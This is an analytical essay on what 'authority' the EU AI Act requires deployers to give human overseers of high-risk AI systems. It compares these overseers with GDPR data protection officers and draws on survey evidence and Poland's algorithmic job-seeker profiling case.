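# Real authority for the human overseers required by the EU AI Act

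## What the AI Act requires of human overseers

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It requires human oversight for uses that it classes as high-risk, so people must supervise the system while it is in use and be able to step in when it goes wrong. One such person might be an employee of a consumer lender who reviews the loan refusals that a credit-scoring system proposes. An applicant with irregular freelance income scores just below the cut-off, and the employee reads the file and thinks the refusal is a mistake. The Act gives the employee a fair amount of information and controls for intervening, but only the word "authority" addresses whether the employee's disagreement has any effect.

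The Act divides the duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the current Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains both definitions. In the example, the lender is the deployer and the provider is probably a software company, although a bank that builds a scoring model for its own use is both.

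An AI system can be high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including credit assessment, employment, education and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Annex I lists product-safety laws, and an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that those laws cover and that needs a third-party conformity assessment.

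### What the system must let an overseer do

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that natural persons can oversee them effectively while they are in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). The aim of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, identify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

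Article 14(4) then lists what the system must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected performance. The lender's employee would need to know, for instance, if the model is unreliable for people with short credit histories.
- (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Act singles out systems that recommend something for a human to decide, which is exactly the lender's arrangement.
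- (c) Interpret the output correctly. A score of 540 is little use to someone who does not know whether it stands for a probability of default or a rank among applicants.
- (d) Decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) Intervene in the system's operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Point (b) mentions only automation bias. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) points out that this is one of many psychological influences on an overseer, and that the point omits others, such as exhaustion and motivation. The paper also explains why awareness of the bias may not help much. The bias is most likely when a system performs well, because it is then rational for the overseer to pay attention to other things, and a long run without bad consequences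 leads to what psychologists call learned carelessness.

Article 14(4) puts the duty on the provider, which must supply the system in a form that enables overseers to do the things listed. A credit-scoring product with a working override field meets point (d). The product still complies if the lender tells its staff not to use the field or requires the head of credit to approve every override. Any breach would be the lender's, under a different article.

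Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification (software that picks a person out by comparing, say, a face with a database). A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover credit scoring, and it does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. That exception probably covers much of the technology's use.

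### What the employer must supply

Article 26(2), as published on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 3 of the Act, which sets out its definitions, does not define "authority". But it defines a deployer as an organisation that uses an AI system "under its authority". This suggests that an overseer's authority has to come from the deployer, which delegates part of its own.

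Under the Act's preamble, deployers should ensure that overseers have authority "to properly fulfil those tasks" (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 91 Definition of special responsibilities and obligations for deployers*). This ties the amount of authority to the job. Together with points (d) and (e) of Article 14(4), it supports a decent argument that an overseer who cannot override anything lacks the necessary authority. But recitals only help to interpret the binding articles, and this one leaves open whether an overseer may act alone or against a manager's wishes. Instead of "authority", the Austrian regulator's guidance, RTR's *Deployer obligations*, uses "authorisation", a narrower term because even a user account has authorisation.

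A useful definition of authority would need to include both the legally recognised right and the practical means to disregard, override or stop a system without the consent of those who gain from its output. The condition about consent matters at the lender, where the automated refusals keep a manager's costs down. If the employee's override takes effect only once that manager agrees to it, the employee can only make suggestions.

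Article 26(3) could weaken the duty to assign overseers. It makes that duty "without prejudice" to the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities when it implements the oversight measures indicated by the provider. In EU drafting, the phrase means that one rule leaves another intact, so a lender could argue that it remains free to decide how many reviewers it has, how many files each must clear in a day and whom they report to. The better reading is probably that this freedom doesn't cover arrangements that defeat oversight, because it exists for the purpose of implementing oversight. No court can rule on the question until the duty applies.

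The strongest power in Article 26, suspending use of the system, belongs to the deployer as an organisation. Paragraph 5 requires the deployer to monitor the system and to suspend use if it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may create a risk (broadly, to health, safety or fundamental rights). It must then inform, without undue delay, the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act's rules on AI systems. The paragraph does not specify who in the organisation decides whether there is reason to consider that such a risk may exist, or whether an overseer's warning is sufficient reason.

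A deployer that is a financial institution with governance duties under EU financial services law meets the monitoring obligation by complying with those governance rules. The wording covers only monitoring, so the duty to suspend probably still applies. But a lender could monitor its scoring model entirely through its ordinary risk-management structure, without involving the employee who reads the files.

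Beyond this, the Act has no rule on an overseer's independence or dismissal. It does not forbid a lender from telling a reviewer how to decide a case, capping the number of overrides, or giving the oversight job to someone whose bonus depends on the system's output. Such practices might leave an overseer without the "necessary" authority, but that argument again relies on one undefined word. Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them at work, but it protects the workers subject to the system, and the overseer is usually not one of them. Article 2(11) allows Member States to keep or adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, so national law could partly fill the gap.

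### Case reviewers, system overseers and people who only click

The Act uses one description for everyone a deployer assigns to oversight, but Article 14(4) describes at least two jobs. A case reviewer checks individual outputs and mainly needs to interpret them and override the wrong ones, as in points (c) and (d). A system overseer watches how the system performs as a whole and can have it suspended, which is closer to points (a) and (e).

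The lender's employee is a case reviewer. Suppose an update to the model makes it refuse a third more freelancers than before. The employee would see only a series of plausible refusals, because the increase is visible only in the aggregate figures. A system overseer with those figures would see the increase but would know nothing about the particular applicant whose income is irregular but sound. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) similarly distinguishes real-time oversight of single decisions from systemic oversight of patterns, adds a check on legal compliance, and suggests spreading these tasks across different roles and levels of the organisation. The two kinds of overseer also need different authority, because reversing a refusal affects one loan decision, while suspending the model may stop the lender's lending for the day. Article 26(2) does not require a deployer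 to appoint both.

Oversight also requires more than having a person somewhere in the decision process. Baum and Laux distinguish two roles by how the person affects the decision. A human is "in the loop" if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A human is "on the loop" if the process runs by default but the person can prevent, change or override the result. At the lender, the employee is in the loop if no refusal letter leaves until the employee confirms it, and on the loop if the letters go out at six every evening unless the employee pulls one.

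A gate can be useless. Someone who must click "approve" on every refusal, and does so without judging any of them, is a necessary part of the process and oversees nothing. Baum and Laux use this to contrast Article 14 with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing". Lawyers widely read Article 22 as asking whether a human took part. Article 14 asks for effective oversight, a harder thing to fake. (Even under the GDPR, a person at the end of the process may not be enough: in its *SCHUFA* judgment the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.)

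Baum and Laux go further and hold that an overseer, as overseer, is never a necessary link in the default chain. The Act does not fully fit this claim. The two-person check in Article 14(5) is a gate by their definition, since nobody may act on the match without it, and Article 14(4)(b) plainly covers people who take decisions on a system's recommendation. This is only a minor objection, because they do not offer their scheme as a reading of the Act's terms. Their practical warning holds either way. When one person is both gate and overseer, conflicts of interest and automation bias can result, because that person is checking a process they also have to keep moving. The lender's employee, with a queue to clear, is in that position. Baum and Laux propose either a structurally independent overseer higher up or a system that shows reviewers where their judgment departs from an independent benchmark.

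### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues offer a test for whether a given overseer can reduce risk, which is the purpose of oversight under Article 14(2). They ask what a person would need to do this and identify four conditions, each necessary and together sufficient.

The overseer must have causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much power they need depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants it may be enough to overwrite a recommendation and report the problem to the provider. Sterz and colleagues exclude what they call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that is broken or an intervention that the workplace ignores by default, as happens at many review desks.

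Epistemic access means knowing enough, though not everything, about the risk and how to reduce it to act in time. Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through, which includes being able to pay attention. Supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles, for example, may be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, and oversight then fails even though the controls work. Fitting intentions means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due. A racist in charge of an admissions system could use a working override function to disadvantage applicants of colour.

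All four conditions are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in a given setting. The test is therefore of limited use to a regulator who has to make a yes-or-no decision. It is more useful for showing who is responsible for what, because the provider and the employer contribute unequally to the four conditions.

| Condition | What the provider can supply | What the employer decides | Nearest text in the Act |
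|---|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | Override and stop functions | Whether an override takes effect, and who must agree to it | Article 14(4)(d) and (e); "authority" in Article 26(2) |
| Access to information | Readable outputs, explanations, logs | Training, access to the applicant's file, minutes per case | Article 14(4)(a) and (c); "competence" and "training" in Article 26(2) |
| Self-control | Little | Workload, rest, variety in the work | Article 14(4)(b), (d) and (e), in part |
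| Fitting intentions | Very little | Targets, competing duties, what follows from an override | No direct equivalent |

The lower half of the table matters most. Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder an overseer. Five are features of the system's technical design, and none of those five affects the overseer's self-control or intentions. Both depend on the individual and the workplace, so a provider could not secure them even by complying perfectly with Article 14.

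Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who must pick the best candidates and also guard against unfair rankings. These duties conflict whenever fairness means inviting someone who looks weaker on paper. Accountability can make reviewers more careful if they expect to explain each decision, but a reviewer who has to file a report after every override, and doubts that the explanation will satisfy anyone, may stop overriding. Time pressure first harms reviewers' understanding and, in extreme cases, their power to intervene at all. Sterz and colleagues reason their way to these links rather than measure them, and they say that many need considerable empirical research. Still, the links make it hard to read "authority" in Article 26(2) as a matter of system permissions alone, since the employer can undo the effect of a permission without changing the software.

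### When the duties begin

The lender's employee cannot rely on any of this yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026 and postponed its rules on high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26. The rules for Annex III uses, such as credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. The legislators said they postponed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

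Critics attacked the postponement from opposite sides. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* objects that employers, schools, police forces and welfare offices already use such systems, and that delay leaves the people affected without human oversight and the Act's other safeguards for longer. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act regulates too much and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

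Raposo's description of the wording of the oversight rules is accurate. The amending regulation lists its changes to the Act article by article, skipping from Article 11 to Article 17 and from Article 25 to Article 27. Articles 14 and 26 are therefore unchanged since their adoption in 2024, and "authority" is still undefined. A change to Article 96 may help, since the European Commission must now issue guidelines on applying Article 26 as well as Article 14.

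The rules for AI in products are less settled. A new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit certain requirements, including those of Article 14, where other product law protects people at least as well. The Commission could not use this power to limit Article 26, so the duty to assign an overseer with authority would still apply in full. For machinery, the amendment removes the Act's direct application and requires the Commission to write the relevant design requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation by August 2028. The provisions it must carry over include Article 14 but not Article 26. An AI-controlled press could then be built for human oversight while the employer has no duty under the AI Act to give the person overseeing it any authority over it.

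The amendment also softened Article 4, on AI literacy, which has applied since February 2025 to providers and deployers of all AI systems. They previously had to take measures to ensure, as best they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. Now they must take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. The legislators thought the old duty too burdensome, especially for small firms. For overseers of high-risk systems, the weakening should be temporary, because Article 26(2) will still require them to have the necessary competence and training. Until December 2027, though, Article 4 is the only one of these provisions that the lender's employee can cite, and it does not mention authority.

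Article 26(2) may never apply to some overseers. Under the revised Article 111(2), the Act covers high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This exception extends to deployers, and the preamble to the text in the Official Journal of the European Union explains that if a single unit was sold in time, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event, but private lenders have no such deadline. If a private lender buys a scoring system that was first sold in 2027 and nobody significantly alters the design, the lender appears to owe its reviewer nothing under Article 26(2), in 2028 or later. Lenders often retrain such models, so much will depend on whether retraining counts as a significant change in design, a term Article 3 does not define.

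## The data protection officer and what its record can show

The AI Act does not explain what gives an overseer authority, but EU law has a much fuller rule for another employee who has to check their own employer, the data protection officer (DPO). Since May 2018, the GDPR has required many organisations to appoint a DPO to advise them on data protection law and monitor their compliance. Surveys of DPOs give some evidence of how the role's legal protections have worked. There is no such evidence for AI overseers, because the duty to assign them has not yet begun.

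The lender's DPO might be a lawyer in its compliance department. Before the lender buys a credit-scoring system, the DPO asks which personal data the model uses and whether that use is lawful. Later the DPO trains the staff who handle the data and answers applicants who ask what data the lender holds about them. The DPO does not normally read the freelancer's file and cannot approve the loan.

### Who must appoint a DPO

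Article 37 requires a DPO at every public authority or body, except courts acting in their judicial capacity. It also requires one where an organisation's core activities involve regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale, or large-scale processing of sensitive data such as health records or criminal convictions. A lender that scores every applicant probably meets the monitoring test. Other organisations can choose to appoint one.

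The DPO must have expert knowledge of data protection law and practice. They can be an employee or an outside contractor, and several companies or public bodies can share one. The organisation must publish the DPO's contact details and give them to the data protection authority, the national regulator that enforces the GDPR. The EU's own institutions and some Member States already had DPOs before the GDPR. By 2023 more than 700,000 organisations had registered a DPO, according to research cited in *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), a report by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together.

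### What Article 38 guarantees

Article 38 contains six guarantees that matter for a comparison with AI overseers:

- Early involvement. The organisation must involve the DPO "properly and in a timely manner" in all issues that relate to the protection of personal data. The lender should consult its DPO before it signs the contract for the scoring system, not after the first complaint.
- Resources. The organisation must give the DPO what the tasks require, including access to personal data and processing operations and the means to keep their knowledge up to date. The article sets no minimum budget or number of hours.
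- No instructions. Nobody may instruct the DPO on how to carry out the tasks. The head of credit can disagree with the DPO's opinion of the scoring system but cannot dictate it.
- No dismissal or penalty for doing the job. This does not make the DPO impossible to dismiss, because the protection covers only the performance of the DPO's tasks.
- Direct reporting to the highest level of management, so that a middle manager cannot bury an unwelcome opinion.
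- No conflict of interests. A DPO may have other duties, but the organisation must ensure that they do not conflict with the role. In *X-Fab Dresden* (2023) the EU's Court of Justice held that a conflict may exist if the DPO's other position involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data.

The Court said the last rule is meant to preserve the DPO's "functional independence", a phrase that fits most of the list. The organisation pays the DPO who checks it, but the DPO is supposed to be free from its instructions, competing interests and punishments while doing that work.

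Under Article 39, the DPO's tasks are to inform and advise the organisation and its staff, monitor compliance, advise on data protection impact assessments (written analyses of the risks of a planned use of data), cooperate with the data protection authority and act as its contact point. None of these tasks includes a power to decide. Under guidelines that the EDPB has endorsed, even the impact assessment is the organisation's job. The organisation can also reject the DPO's advice.

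### How the EDPB survey worked

In 2023, 25 data protection authorities investigated whether DPOs have the position and resources that the GDPR requires. Most used a common questionnaire that either an organisation or its DPO could fill in. Poland's authority relied on investigations it had already started, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, adapted the questions.

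The authorities contacted 42,875 organisations and 19,087 DPOs. They received completed questionnaires from 15,108 organisations (about 35%) but only 2,382 DPOs (about 12%).

Each authority chose whom to ask. The Austrian authority questioned eleven banks, the Danish one municipalities and the Czech one ministries, while the authorities of Belgium, Spain and several other countries contacted every DPO registered with them. Replies per authority ranged from 10 to 10,257.

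The EDPB calculated most of its EU-wide figures as means or medians of the national percentages, so those figures describe a typical country rather than a typical DPO. Suppose that half of ten respondents in one country, and 90% of ten thousand in another, consider their DPO's resources sufficient. The mean for the two countries is 70%, although almost 90% of all respondents gave that answer. There is a good reason for this method, because one authority handled well over half of all the replies and would otherwise have dominated every result.

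The common questionnaire did not ask how large an organisation was or what kinds of data it processed, so nobody can use the results to compare lenders with hospitals. It asked about the DPO's position and work, but not whether the organisation's use of data became more lawful. The survey also had no comparison group of internal checkers without the guarantees, so it cannot show that the guarantees caused the good conditions it found. It is better at showing where organisations fall short of the guarantees they are already required to provide.

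### Organisations mostly graded themselves

Organisations supplied 86% of the replies, and they were replying to regulators with the power to fine them. The EDPB warns that these organisations may have described their compliance more favourably than their DPOs would have. Phil Lee of the consultancy Digiphile made the same point to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and added that the low response rate may have left out whole industries.

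The answers fit this suspicion, since respondents reported better compliance when the authority was conducting a formal investigation than when it was running a large anonymous survey. Part of that difference may be real, because the formal investigations covered small, selected groups such as the Austrian banks.

DPOs also gave less favourable answers than organisations. Averaged across countries, 28% of organisations but 21% of DPOs said the DPO was involved in data protection issues all the time, and 55% of organisations but 40% of DPOs said the DPO always had sufficient information. Gaullier, Gilligan and colleagues put similar questions to 1,120 DPOs in April and May 2024 for *In the DPO's Own Words*, this time anonymously and on behalf of CEDPO, a confederation of DPO associations. The figures were lower again, at 15% for involvement and 36% for information.

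The three groups came from different countries and employers, so these gaps do not measure how much the organisations exaggerated. 78% of CEDPO's respondents were German or French. CEDPO also campaigns for DPOs, so its survey may be biased in the opposite direction. Only 21% of its respondents rated their working conditions as fully compliant with the GDPR, although another 57% thought them compliant to some extent. A third had never experienced any of the obstructions on CEDPO's list. These included having no budget, and returning from leave to find that someone had replaced a negative impact assessment with a positive one in the DPO's name.

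For most purposes, the EDPB survey's bad results deserve more trust than its good ones. If a fair number of organisations tell their own regulator that they fall short on a guarantee, the true number is probably higher.

### The authorities' divided verdict

Each authority judged the results for its own country or sector. Ten were broadly satisfied: those of Austria, Cyprus, Denmark, Ireland, Italy, Liechtenstein, Lithuania, Malta and Spain, and the European Data Protection Supervisor. Four, in Croatia, the Czech Republic, Finland and Greece, considered awareness and compliance low or insufficient. Portugal's authority found reasonable awareness of the rules but a significant deficit in compliance. The Dutch authority thought awareness was far above average, and attributed its results to having invited only registered DPOs to answer.

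The majority is ten to four, but some of the ten verdicts rest on little evidence. Austria's covers eleven banks, and all the answers came from the organisations rather than their DPOs, according to the national report in an appendix published by the EDPB (2024). Denmark's authority was satisfied with its municipalities but still saw plenty of room for improvement.

The EDPB's press release, *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), called the results "encouraging" but said that too many DPOs still lacked the position the law requires. It attributed the encouraging results to what most of the DPOs "interrogated" had declared, but organisations rather than DPOs had filled in about six of every seven questionnaires.

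### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent surveys are narrower and mostly support the gloomier reading. The French regulator, the CNIL, surveyed 2,390 DPOs in November 2025. According to its report, *Les DPO à l’heure de l’IA* (2026), 77% worked without a team and 66% had no budget. Among DPOs employed in-house, including those shared between organisations, 60% spent at most a quarter of their working time on the role.

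The CNIL also sorted its respondents into three profiles. About 16% were specialists, typically in organisations with over a thousand staff, and 93% of them had a budget. Another 32% were occasional DPOs with very little time for the role, and only 4% of them had a budget. Any average across all DPOs therefore combines heads of privacy offices with people at small firms who do the job for a few hours a month.

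The privacy campaign group noyb surveyed DPOs and other privacy professionals in July 2025. *Evidence-based GDPR Optimisation* (2026) analyses 510 of the responses. Among respondents working for organisations that decide how to use personal data, 82% thought that current risk assessments lead to a predefined outcome. The respondents came through noyb's own newsletter and social media accounts, so they may be more critical than most. The result is still a warning about advisory roles, because the GDPR most clearly requires an organisation to seek its DPO's advice on impact assessments. Management could settle the conclusion beforehand even if the DPO had every guarantee in Article 38.

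The CNIL's *What are the economic benefits of having a DPO for a company?* (2025) found that the role is often profitable, particularly for companies with a positive approach to compliance. This gives employers a reason to support a DPO, but profit is not evidence that the people whose data they hold are better protected. PwC Luxembourg's *2026 Luxembourg market survey* (2026) found a clear rise in operational barriers for DPOs and heads of information security, including internal silos and the spread of unsanctioned technology.

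### Is an AI overseer enough like a DPO?

A central difficulty for both the DPO and the overseer is that their pay and prospects depend on an organisation that may lose money or time if they do their job well. Otherwise their work differs a good deal. The lender has one DPO, who looks at its use of personal data in general and writes opinions that management may decline to follow. It might have forty case reviewers, many of them junior, each with a queue of refusals. A reviewer's override is supposed to change what happens to an applicant that day.

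In *AI Officer and DPO* (2026), the European Federation of Data Protection Officers (EFDPO) argues that the analogy is close. It says the GDPR and the AI Act both assess risk from the viewpoint of the affected person rather than the organisation, require impact assessments in some cases, and call for a "second line of defence", a control function separate from the managers who run the business. The federation therefore expects an AI governance officer to need a position similar to the DPO's, even though no statute guarantees it. It also sees the DPO as the natural candidate for the job, though a federation of DPOs has an interest in that conclusion.

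The EFDPO compares the DPO with someone who sets rules for AI and supervises compliance with them across the organisation, but the AI Act does not create that role. Article 26(2) is about the people a deployer assigns to oversee a particular system. The comparison fits a system overseer fairly well, since that person also looks for patterns and reports on them. It fits the lender's employee with the freelancer's file much less well.

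Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, separates the two roles. A human reviewer needs the authority and competence to alter an automated decision. The DPO has advisory powers, and can check whether the organisation sets proper standards for its reviewers or offer a second opinion. On this account, the analogy between them confuses reviewers with someone who monitors how the organisation uses them, though Levitina does not set out to attack it. Levitina also recommends protection against retaliation for workers who challenge automated decisions, which is close to what Article 38 gives DPOs, so at least one guarantee seems to apply even when the roles are kept separate.

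Another difficulty is proving that human oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that regulators can check matters such as documentation against standards and checklists, but cannot easily check effectiveness this way. Compliance with much of Article 38 can be checked from documents. An authority can read a DPO's contract, look at the organisation chart and ask for last year's report to the board. A reviewer might have equally good documents on file and still approve every refusal in ten seconds.

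The main difference between a DPO and an AI overseer is that the overseer needs the power to make decisions. A DPO stays independent partly by not deciding how the organisation uses data, since otherwise the DPO would be reviewing their own choices. But an overseer who can only advise has no authority. If legislators simply copied Articles 38 and 39 of the GDPR into the AI Act, overseers would be well protected but unable to override anything.

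The conflict is smaller for case reviewers than for system overseers. An employee who reverses one refusal does not decide why or how the lender processes personal data, which was the Court's concern in *X-Fab Dresden*. A system overseer who suspends the model comes closer to such a decision, so it would be better for the lender to have someone else audit whether the suspension was justified.

### Which lessons carry over

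Each guarantee therefore needs testing separately against the two kinds of overseer. The table applies them to the lender.

| Guarantee for the DPO | Case reviewer | System overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Early involvement | Mostly no. The reviewer's work starts once the system is running | Yes, before purchase and before major updates |
| Resources | Yes, mainly enough minutes per file and access to the applicant's documents | Yes, including performance data and technical help |
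| No instructions | Yes for the outcome of a case, but the reviewer must still apply the lending policy | Yes for findings and for the decision to suspend |
| No dismissal or penalty | Yes | Yes |
| Direct reporting to top management | No. Forty reviewers cannot each report to the board, so they need a route to the system overseer | Yes |
| No conflict of interests | In part. A bonus for clearing files quickly is a conflict, but deciding cases is the job | Yes. The head of consumer lending should not hold the role |

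The rule against instructions is the hardest to adapt. A DPO can form an opinion on the law without regard to the lender's commercial aims, but a case reviewer works within a lending policy that the lender is entitled to set. A reviewer who ignored that policy would be approving loans on personal preference. A workable rule would let managers set the general criteria but stop them from dictating the result in a particular case or capping the number of overrides.

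The failures of DPOs are a safer guide to how AI overseers will fare than their successes. A DPO is usually an expert with a role defined in legislation and a direct line to the regulator. If organisations neglect the guarantees given to such a person, a junior reviewer who can cite only the word "authority" will probably not do better. A lender might have more reason to staff its review desk, because it needs reviewers to get its decisions out, while a DPO produces nothing that it sells. But that is a reason to pay for speed rather than for careful checking. Where DPOs do have influence, it may come from their expertise or seniority, and a lender would not give a case reviewer either one merely by copying the wording of Article 38.

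The DPO record cannot answer some questions about either kind of overseer. DPOs have no power under the GDPR to stop a system, so surveys of them cannot show how often people use such a power or what happens to them when they do. DPOs also do not spend their days deciding whether to accept a machine's output, so their experience reveals little about automation bias. Evidence on both has to come from people who work with automated decisions.

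## The power to override or stop a system

To rescue the freelancer's application, the lender's employee has to first notice that the refusal looks wrong, then have a control that changes it and permission to use that control, and then use it. The new decision then has to stand. If any of these five conditions isn't met, the applicant receives the same refusal letter, and nobody can tell from the letter which one failed.

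### From alert to changed outcome

The employee can notice a problem more easily if the system flags it, for example with a warning on the freelancer's file that the score is unreliable for irregular incomes. The provider has to build that warning, and many systems have no such feature. According to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), automated systems often cannot reliably assess the limits of their own abilities. Even a system that detects high uncertainty may have no way to pass the case to a person. The lender shares responsibility for noticing problems, because it decides whether the employee has the time and documents to look beyond the score.

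The employee then needs a control that works. The EDPS warns that override tools can be unclear or slow to respond, and gives the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of people struggling to override automation. Its pilots had inadequate training and little information about the software that sometimes pushed the aircraft's nose down, and two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. A control can also work on the screen but fail to change the outcome. If the lender's letter-writing program uses the original score, the employee can change "refuse" to "approve" and the refusal will still go out at six. The provider is responsible for the override function under Article 14 of the AI Act. But if the lender connected the two programs, the lender is probably at fault.

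The lender alone decides whether its staff may override the system. It can limit overrides to small loans, require the head of credit to sign each override, or informally discourage staff from overriding at all, and the provider may never find out.

Denying overseers permission to override a system can already have legal consequences under Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers solely automated decisions. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) cites European guidelines under which an organisation cannot avoid that article by "fabricating human involvement". *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) defines human intervention as requiring a person with the competence and authority to change the output. A lender that forbids its reviewers to change refusals may therefore be making solely automated decisions. Loan applicants can make this argument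 now, before Article 26(2) of the AI Act applies, but it gives the reviewers no rights.

An employee who has permission to override or stop the system may still not do so. They may think the system has more information than they do, find that overriding its output takes longer than accepting it, or fear being blamed if the freelancer defaults.

Finally, the employee's decision has to remain in effect. A manager could restore the refusal the next morning, or an overnight recalculation could overwrite the decision. Article 14(4)(d) covers the overseer's ability to override the system, but neither it nor Article 26 regulates what a manager may do to the overseer's decision afterwards.

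The provider is thus mainly responsible for providing the control, and the deployer for letting overseers use it and for whether their decisions stand. Responsibility for some features depends on how they are set up. For example, a provider might sell software with an optional setting that holds every override until a supervisor approves it. If the lender switches that setting on, the restriction is the lender's choice. But if the provider made the setting impossible to switch off, no overseer could override anything alone, and the provider might itself be in breach of Article 14(4)(d).

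### The Polish job-seeker system

An override can exist in the rules and the software and still hardly ever be used, as researchers have documented in Poland. From 2014 to 2019, a computer program sorted the country's registered unemployed into three "profiles" that determined what help they could receive. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) describes how it worked.

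The program scored the answers to 24 questions. It took eight answers, such as age, education and length of unemployment, from existing records. A client counsellor at the local employment office entered the other sixteen during an interview. The program then calculated two values, "distance from labour market" and "job readiness", and assigned a profile. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of services. People in the third profile, about a third of the unemployed, could not use any regular services, and the special programmes meant for them hardly existed. Job-seekers had no right of appeal against their profile.

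That left the counsellors as the main safeguard. The labour ministry allowed them to change a profile, and the software included the option, but they seldom used it. According to ministry figures from 2015, 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, but they did so in only 0.58% of all cases. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives just under 1%, and even the highest count is below 4%.

If about half the counsellors managed to change a profile, the control worked, so the problem must have arisen at another step.

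Counsellors could accept the computer's profile without further work, but they were supposed to type a justification if they changed it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska give this requirement as one reason counsellors were reluctant to do so, because it took time and because the ministry could check what they had changed. The software displayed a highlighted warning that it registered every change.

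The ministry also took a narrow view of the override's purpose, advising counsellors in its handbook that they could change a profile if they sensed a discrepancy between a job-seeker's attitude and answers. This makes the override a defence against people who try to trick the system, and does little to help a counsellor who thinks the formula has misjudged an honest job-seeker. The EDPS adds that counsellors lacked clear guidelines on when and how to override.

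Counsellors had heavy workloads, with an average of 234 unemployed people each in 2014. The average interview lasted 5.2 minutes in December of that year, and most interviews in 2015 took no more than four minutes. Writing a justification might have taken as long as the interview.

The EDPS reports that local managers in Poland in some instances discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. These managers restricted a power that both the ministry's rules and the software provided. The EDPS relies on a secondary source for the Polish case and does not say how many offices had such bans.

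The primary research is at least consistent with this account. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, drew on interviews, documents and statistics and found that frontline staff were reluctant to override the algorithm even though they were critical of it, so excessive trust in the computer cannot be the whole explanation. They point to policy and organisational factors, and AlgorithmWatch mentions lack of time and fear of supervisors. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, adds professional and technological factors, and criticises earlier research for concentrating on reviewers' cognitive limits. Training in automation bias, the AI Act's most specific answer to passive reviewers, would have done little for a counsellor who already disagreed with the computer but whose manager had banned overrides.

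Counsellors could also influence a profile without overriding anything. One question was what made it difficult for the person to take up work, and its 22 possible answers did not include homelessness or a criminal record. If a person was homeless, the counsellors whom Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska interviewed in their earlier study could tick the nearest answer, such as "too much competition", keep asking until they found a difficulty that was on the list, or make sure that the person ended up in the third profile, whatever the automated score.

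A carefully chosen answer would not appear as an override in the ministry's statistics. Job-seekers could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked, so they could not correct them. Counsellors may have helped some people by choosing answers this way, but those who sent homeless people to the third profile excluded them from most support. A recorded override is better for the person affected, as long as the record does not deter counsellors from overriding the system.

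### Why a low override rate is not enough

The low rate of 0.58% could mean that the counsellors lacked authority, but it could also mean that the system was nearly always right or that the counsellors failed to notice its mistakes.

A simple formula separates these explanations. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong outputs that reviewers detect, and *a* the share of detected errors that they then correct. If reviewers never override a correct output, then:

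override rate = *e* × *d* × *a*

Two hypothetical lenders each refuse 1,000 applicants. At the first, six refusals are wrong, and the reviewers find and reverse all six. At the second, 120 are wrong. The reviewers find 60 of them but reverse only six, because the head of credit objects to reversing the other 54. Both lenders have an override rate of 0.6%, but *a* is 100% at the first and 10% at the second. A lack of authority lowers *a*, but nobody can calculate *a* from the override rate alone.

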